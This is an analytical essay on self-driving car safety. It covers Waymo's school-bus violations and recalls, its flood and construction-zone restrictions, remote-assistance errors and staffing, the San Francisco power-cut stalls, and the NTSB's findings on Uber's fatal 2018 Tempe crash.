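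Monitoring rates is a good way to catch a regression, since the rate should jump soon after a release, but it is slow when the situation is rare. The August release did not reach wide use until mid-September, and Waymo knows of no event before 22 September. If a smaller group of cars was running the release in the meantime, they didn't expose the fault. NHTSA had one case, but it reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before. Waymo eventually linked the fault to 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November.

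### What the bus cameras caught

Austin's school district could detect violations itself because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. By late November, it had documented 19 cases involving Waymos since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, the district's lawyer wrote that one car had passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it. Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

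A camera on the bus is valuable because it records a car passing the stop arm regardless of how the car's software classified the situation. A manufacturer's monitoring relies on the car's own records, and an automatic search of them might miss the event if the software classed the manoeuvre as a proper way of making room for a bus.

Waymo could also estimate what share of these violations its monitoring catches by matching the district's independently collected list against its own. If Waymo had already flagged 15 of the district's 19 cases, for example, its monitoring would be catching roughly four in five, and the company could use that rate to estimate how many it misses in cities without cameras. Waymo's recall report gives no such figure.

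Cameras also distort the comparison between cities. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports there depended on somebody happening to see the car, while Austin had automated enforcement. The difference between Austin's 19 violations and Atlanta's six is therefore weak evidence of where the cars behaved worse. Cities with no reports may also have had violations that nobody saw.

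### Violations after the fix

On 24 November, a week after the last car received the update, NHTSA's head of defect investigations wrote to Waymo (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it. On 5 December Waymo said it would file a recall. The company said it believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

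All the cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change any of them. But it put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to hold Waymo to.

The Austin cases were already a reason to doubt that remedy. CBT News reported five violations in November and another on 1 December. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, so some of the November violations may have involved cars still running the old software, but the car in the December violation had the new software. Waymo filed its recall report on 10 December without mentioning that violation, and the last citation it linked to the fault dates from 14 November. The December violation may have had a different cause or brought no citation.

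More violations followed in the new year, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also began investigating the Austin cases. The NTSB investigates accidents and issues non-binding recommendations. Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the agency's filing, adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number confidential. The query was still open on 23 November, when Claims Journal reported on Waymo's latest recalls.

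The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the period after the fix was probably longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that NHTSA counted 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 20 school weeks. Most would then have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 40%. Still, the cars kept passing stopped buses, so either the fix failed to remove the fault it was aimed at or the cars had other faults with the same result. NHTSA's query is meant to find out which.

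Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) also reports this claim in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* and specifies that it refers to citations over school buses. If true, the claim is good evidence that Waymo's citation rate fell. Waymo received twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received about 34 during the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November 2026. If it received none, the true rate is, at 95% confidence, below about a tenth of the old one.

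That conclusion holds only if police and schools were looking for violations as hard as before. Also, not every violation leads to a citation, and Waymo's first event led to none. Still, the company's claim and the regulator's can both be right if the later violations happened mainly between mid-November and March. In that case, the November fix was not enough on its own, and something Waymo did afterwards probably worked. Waymo could show this by publishing monthly counts of its violations.

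### Are the cars better than human drivers at this?

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. According to Koopman, the company maintains that its cars did better than people even before the fix, but he roughly estimates that the cars did perhaps ten times worse. Waymo's recall report contains no figures for either side.

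The useful rate for comparing Waymo with human drivers is illegal passes divided by encounters, meaning the times a vehicle came upon a stopped school bus and had a duty to wait. Miles driven would be a poor basis, because a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus. Waymo can count both passes and encounters from its logs. For human drivers, illegal passes are easy to count because enforcement cameras are there to catch them, but someone would have to go through the footage to count the drivers who stopped.

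A shortcut is to compare the cars' share of violations with their share of the traffic. Suppose Austin's cameras caught 4,000 illegal passes (an invented figure) over the same months in which they caught 19 by Waymos. If Waymos were one in 1,000 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, we would expect four passes at the human rate, and 19 would be nearly five times that. If they were one in 100, we would expect 40, and 19 would be less than half that. Both shares are plausible, so Waymos could be either worse or better than human drivers. Waymo could help to supply the real share, but until somebody publishes it, neither the company's claim nor Koopman's has much evidence to support it.

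Even a fair violation rate would count every pass of a stopped school bus equally. A Waymo that passes at 5 miles an hour while its sensors track the children is less dangerous than a driver who passes at 35 while looking at a phone. Waymo makes part of this argument in its recall report, where it says that the ability to detect people and avoid collisions remained fully functional. The argument is reasonable, but a child who assumes that a stopped car will stay stopped may step out in front of it.

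Koopman also argues that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. That is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver. But he reports that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. People evidently change their behaviour after a ticket, and a fleet in which every car runs the same software ought to be easier to correct than thousands of separate drivers.

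The human rate was only part of what Waymo had to consider in its October 2025 decision. The fault was new and apparently absent from the previous release. A car that does better than the average driver but worse than its previous version still has a fault that should be fixed.

### Restricting the cars before there is a fix

In its 2026 recalls, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a fix. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected water that might be too deep, and drove into it at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided on a recall covering 3,791 systems.

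The recall covers software from as far back as March 2022, so Waymo had no earlier version without the fault to return to, and it could not know how long a repair would take. Narrower limits were the only quick protection short of taking the cars off the road.

About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. A day later, Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of how they handled construction zones.

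Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones again after attempted fixes. After the April events in Phoenix, Waymo first restricted freeway driving, then moved to what it called operational mitigations. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman takes this to mean measures such as keeping the cars out of mapped construction zones. Waymo halted all freeway driving on 19 May, the day after its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists a restriction on freeway driving as the interim measure for the June recall.

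The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. When California imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the pattern had continued despite the earlier restriction and the corrective steps after May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

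Keeping cars away from flood-prone roads requires a good forecast, and keeping them out of mapped construction zones requires a complete map. When the forecast or map is wrong, the car must rely on its own software, which Waymo already knew was faulty. A ban on all freeway driving requires only that the car identify the road it is on. This makes the ban much more reliable, but it also rules out the great majority of freeway trips, which would have gone well. Waymo started with the narrower kind of restriction for both hazards and had to move to the broader kind within about five weeks.

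Koopman counts Waymo's responses to the school bus, flood and construction zone problems as three quick fixes that each led to further incidents, with a recall only after prominent news stories. He is right about the further incidents, but his claim about timing fits the flood case less well, since Waymo's filing lists a single event and a decision to recall four days later. He also acknowledges that correlation does not prove that the news stories caused the recalls. He asks, more usefully, how many other quick fixes Waymo has made without a recall, since outsiders would not see the ones that worked or the ones that failed unnoticed.

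### Whether a school may ask for a pause

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the usual school pick-up and drop-off times. A limit based on time is reliable because it works even when the car fails to recognise a school bus or nobody yet knows why the violations are continuing. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient.

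A serious argument for refusing to pause is that a pause could cause more injuries than it prevents. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers do. Suppose a pause in Austin removed 30,000 miles of Waymo driving a week (an invented number) and human drivers replaced every mile. There would be about one more injury crash every 11 weeks. Over the same 11 weeks, at its autumn 2025 rate, Waymo would have received about 18 citations for passing buses. The pause would therefore prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than one in 18 of those passes would have hurt somebody.

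That seems too high for cars that move off slowly and can still detect pedestrians. The calculation depends on the invented mileage, and it counts a child hit by a car the same as a sprained neck in a rear-end collision. Someone who gave the child's injury ten times the weight would need only one pass in 180 to do harm. But the argument is good enough to show that the involvement of children does not settle the matter by itself.

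Waymo also had options far less drastic than a full pause. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. In October, before the fix was ready, Waymo could have considered going back to the release from before 20 August, although it would have lost any other improvements in the new version.

The district's request for a pause was reasonable at the time, because Waymo had told the district that the problem was solved, and the district's cameras had then recorded five more violations. Waymo's logs showed how many stopped buses its cars had met and correctly waited for, which might have shown that a pause was unnecessary. Waymo could fairly have refused a full pause if it had published those numbers or offered one of the less disruptive measures.

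A school district in Texas can only ask Waymo to act, and Koopman saw no sign that the state's regulators had imposed any consequence, so the decision stayed with the company. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles can change Waymo's permit, and it is keeping the cars off the freeways until the company shows that its corrections work.

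## Remote assistance for driverless cars: when the human gives the wrong answer

Waymo's November 2025 fix works only if the software recognises that a school bus is signalling. When the software cannot tell, it can send a query to a person, and in Austin on 12 January 2026 that person gave the wrong answer.

### The stop on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence of events. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the undivided street was the first vehicle to stop.

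Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and then the car behind it drove past the bus while the arms were still out, but there was no crash.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and only the Waymo stopped first. If remote assistance had not been available and the Waymo had waited for the bus's arms to fold, it would have obeyed the law.

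Some press accounts go beyond the evidence. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing traffic led the Waymo to send its question. That is plausible, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the Waymo behind the bus, but the car was facing the bus from across the road, where its cameras should have had a view of the stop arms.

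### What nobody has explained

The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. Waymo's agents can watch live video from a car's exterior cameras, according to a 2024 company explanation quoted in a document from the Oregon Legislature. But the three cars that passed the bus drove between it and the Waymo, and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent may also have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't signalling, though both explanations are guesses.

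The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. With separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with what it had detected. Whether the agent could reply "I can't tell" is not public.

Network delay is an unlikely cause of the agent's wrong answer. The bus was stopped long enough for four cars to pass and for a person to reply, so video that arrived a quarter of a second late would have shown much the same scene. Only a far worse connection could have misled the agent.

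It is also unclear why the car accepted the answer. The software's reading of the signals may have been uncertain enough for the "No" to decide the outcome, or Waymo may have programmed it to treat a person's answer to this question as final. In the first case, engineers could require stronger evidence before the car moves. In the second, they would have to change the software so that the person's answer is no longer final.

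The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating another violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA has its own query into the school bus recall. Neither agency has yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

### From the car's question to the person's answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. The remote staff supply context, such as how to handle an unusual road closure, and the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

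Waymo described its own process in its reply to Markey:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of task.
3. The agent replies. Tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car keeps driving itself throughout, and it can follow the advice, delay it or reject it.
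5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The exchange usually takes seconds. Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

The companies divide the work between person and machine differently. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. This is quick, but the agent sees the machine's answer first, which makes automation bias more likely. Waymo's question about the bus, at least as the NTSB quotes it, did not include a proposed answer.

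Remote staff can also do things a car can't. After the collision with a child in Santa Monica in January, an agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can cope without a reply. Aurora's trucks would pull safely off the freeway, for example, and Motional's cars would come to a controlled stop and, if necessary, wait for staff to arrive. A Waymo that loses its connection drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But a car that is still connected may stay where it is while its request waits in a queue, as many did in San Francisco in December 2025.

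### Remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person controls the vehicle's movement directly. Delay matters much more here, because the person steers using an outdated picture and their commands take time to reach the vehicle. At 35 miles an hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car covers nearly five metres in 300 milliseconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of this length can make remote driving dangerous.

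Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. It described this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is far enough to hit something in a tight space.

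In Houston, a remote operator took over a Tesla Model Y that had stopped on a dead-end residential street, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that this was the first crash for which Tesla's federal filing listed a remote operator as the driver, after two earlier incidents involving remote intervention in July 2025 and January 2026. The risk is hard to estimate from three incidents because Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take over. But the incidents do show that a low speed limit is more reliable at reducing the harm from a remote driver's mistakes than at preventing the mistakes.

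Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at a fixed steering angle, to get out of a fast traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### What the companies disclosed

The companies gave Markey these details in their letters and in later correspondence with his staff.

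| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No |
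| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

No federal standard exists, so each company sets its own safety threshold, as Markey's staff inferred from the range of delays. But the staff gave too much weight to differences of milliseconds. The companies don't rely on remote assistants to avoid collisions, and an agent takes seconds to read and answer a question, so an extra tenth of a second in transmission changes little.

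The senator's office also criticised Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Knowing American road rules matters for a question about a school bus, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in January worked in Michigan, so moving the jobs to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

None of the seven companies would say how often people assist their vehicles, which is the more important gap. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives. It said that the car initiates the requests, that no one watches the car to intervene, and that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before an agent responds. Waymo also said that requests per mile had fallen considerably.

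This is a good reason not to judge a company by its requests, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of answers that its cars acted on or the share that were wrong. Waymo must have some idea of that share, because it measures its agents' correctness and withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. Even a very low error rate could matter at Waymo's scale. If its cars acted on 200,000 answers a week (an invented number) and one in 10,000 was wrong, they would act on 20 wrong answers a week.

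Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Why the car did not reject the advice

All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff wrote that the Austin incident "casts doubt" on this claim, and they are right, although it may hold for a different kind of advice.

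When an agent suggests a path, the car can use its sensors to check whether a cyclist or a parked van is in the way, and it can stay stopped however confident the agent is. Waymo says it tests this ability with every software release.

An answer to a factual question is harder to check. The car presumably asked about the bus because its own sensors had not settled the matter. Once the agent answered "No", the software had no reason to wait. The lane ahead was probably clear, so a check for obstacles would not have found a problem, but a child might have crossed a few seconds later. Obeying the stop signal protects that child, and the agent had told the software there was no signal.

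In terms of the earlier formula for human review, the agent turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The companies' assurances mostly concern a collision check, which catches bad paths but does little to reduce this kind of error.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, which would be about 64 cars per agent with the same 70 on duty, but Waymo may have hired more.

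These figures give an upper limit on how often agents can help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so the agents had at most 106 seconds for each ride. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could have given about 3.5 answers per ride, or one every 2.8 miles. The real number is surely much lower, since agents spend part of their time waiting for requests. But the limit is high enough that staffing figures alone cannot show whether a typical ride involves a remote agent.

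One agent for 43 cars can be plenty on an ordinary day. If 1,000 cars each need a 30-second answer once an hour, at unrelated times, about eight agents would be busy on average, and 17 would almost always be enough. But if a citywide event makes each car need an answer every five minutes, the work would occupy 100 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide.

### The power cut in San Francisco

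On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo acknowledged that its remote staff fell behind. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had perhaps 1,000 cars in the city, so some must have stopped more than once.

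The figures don't show whether all the long stops happened at dark traffic lights. If they did, roughly one in five of the cars' 7,000 crossings that day involved a wait of two minutes or more. An answer normally takes seconds.

The stalled cars endangered people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to the SFCTA, one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times.

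The overload also slowed the hotline that emergency services use to get a car moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reported that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost at once, but a fire crew can't rely on having that access. An emergency line needs its own staff, because firefighters are most likely to call it when the cars are also requesting remote assistance.

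Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since changed the software, introduced a way of ranking urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company gave no count of stalled cars at a state conference in January. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there were per agent or when it would have more capacity.

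In its reply to Markey, Zoox said it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they come under strain, can add staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road before the queue builds up would lose some fares, but it would leave fewer cars waiting in junctions.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operations. A regulator could, for example, require a company to show that it can handle a citywide power cut with its usual Saturday staff.

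### When person and machine should have to agree

A human agent can safely settle some questions alone. If the agent wrongly reports that a cabin is clean, the next passenger gets a dirty seat. A bad suggestion for getting around a parked truck is also fairly harmless, because the car can check the path. An agent should be able to make a car more cautious without the software's agreement, for example by telling it to keep waiting for a bus.

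A remote assistant's answer needs stronger safeguards when it would release a car from a duty to wait, such as for a stopped school bus or a police officer's raised hand. Rivers reports that the second of Waymo's November recalls covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In these situations, the car should move only when both the software and the remote assistant judge that the duty to wait has ended.

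Suppose the software wrongly concludes that a bus has stopped signalling once in 100 cases, and an agent does so once in 200. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 20,000 cases. The actual benefit would be smaller, because the agent and the software rely on the same cameras, and a passing van could hide the stop arm from both. The rule also doesn't help when the software is confidently wrong and so doesn't request help.

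If the software can't decide, the car could wait until it detects the stop arm folding or the bus driving away. Waymo could also ask a second agent who doesn't know the first one's answer. Either would have delayed the empty car on East Oltorf Street only briefly.

The same rule would have made the San Francisco power cut worse. A traffic light may stay dark for hours, and a car that waits can block an ambulance. The car can also follow the four-way-stop rule without help, so Waymo was right to let its cars decide more of these cases alone.

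Closed freeway lanes are harder, because a car that has already entered one can do harm whether it stops or keeps driving. In its July recall report to NHTSA, Waymo promised "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars in this position. An agent may be able to find a way out past workers and machinery when the software can't. But getting an answer takes seconds, so the software has to slow the car before anyone can help.

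## Uber's 2018 test car: a safety driver who was not watching

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car had a safety driver, which ought to be the strongest form of human supervision, but that supervision failed. A safety driver sees the road directly and can brake at once, whereas a remote assistant can help only after a car has sent a request.

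The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

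### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path, or what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
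| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second braking delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel at 39 mph |

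The software detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away and tracked her until the collision. It predicted an object's path from how that type of object usually moves and where the object had already been. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but it had no usual pattern of movement for unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software didn't use Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it ignored that object's movement history. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she walked across the road, so it never had enough history to recognise that she was crossing. Just after each change, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she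 would travel along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's way until the last second and a half.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so briefly might not have been enough to predict her crossing. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block, both there and elsewhere. Its operators routinely encountered them, and its training course rehearsed the situation with motorised dummies. The company relied on the operator to deal with this known weakness in the software.

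At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a reasonable concern for a system still in development. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking.

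But the car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. The alarm sounded a second later, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Even then, Uber allowed the software to use maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. The software calculated that it would not, so it planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

The collision was unavoidable at that point only because of Uber's own limits. Police found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so from 43 mph (19.3 metres a second) the Volvo needed

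19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. With full braking from that point, the car would probably still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but much more slowly. Under Uber's limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking could not build up quickly enough.

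### How every backup came to depend on one person

Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever the test software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and because the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was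 meant to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then introduced a tablet simple enough for the driver to use and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more test cars. The passenger's main job had been keeping records, but that person could also watch the road and remind the driver to do so. Vasquez would presumably have been less likely to look at a phone with a colleague beside her. The change also gave the driver a task that required looking away from the road, though Vasquez was not using the tablet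 at the time of the crash.

Uber had a plausible reason for each of these decisions, but each time it relied on an attentive operator to make up for the missing protection. Nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing how much the company was asking of that operator. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who also served as safety manager, had no experience in safety management.

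A rough calculation shows how much a technical backup can help. If the software fails to react to one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 (an invented rate) and the operator misses a third of those failures, one crossing in 3,000 ends in a collision. If factory braking prevents 17 out of 20 of these collisions, as in Volvo's simulation, the rate falls to one in 20,000. The real benefit would be smaller if the same conditions caused both systems to fail, but the factory braking would not depend on where the operator was looking.

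### What the cabin camera recorded

The car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue during the first lap. At 45 mph, a car travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

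In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last glance lasted from about six seconds before impact until about one second before, almost the whole time the software was tracking Herzberg without recognising the danger.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which she had placed in the console before setting off. But according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on another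 phone on her knee. She was looking away from the road in both accounts, though her lawyers' version would make Uber partly responsible for the distraction.

In the dashcam video, Herzberg seems to appear out of the dark about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer who drove the car towards a colleague dressed like Herzberg and with a bicycle saw the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres), but was driving at 5 mph and presumably expected to see somebody. The NTSB estimated more cautiously that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid the crash.

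Uber could have discovered the problem earlier, because a camera recorded the driver on every trip. Its managers said they checked the video infrequently, usually after a report of misconduct. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at her recordings before the crash. If she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, a supervisor who watched ten minutes of video from one of them would very likely have noticed.

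Even with these occasional checks, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy listed using a phone while operating a vehicle as grounds for dismissal. Finding that many violations with limited checking should have led Uber to review every operator's video.

### The causes the investigators named

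The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It traced all three failures to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

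Streaming a television show is a deliberate breach of the rules, but automation complacency helps to explain why a trained operator would take the risk. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Nearly everything in her experience suggested that looking away was harmless. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer.

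Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too. The cars were performing well and recording events had become easier, so the managers decided they could do without the second person. His point matters because a manager who relaxes a safeguard affects every car in the fleet.

Uber tried to keep its operators alert by having them hold their hands and feet near the controls. But it had no device to detect when an operator stopped watching, and its rules allowed 4.5 hours of driving before a mandatory break.

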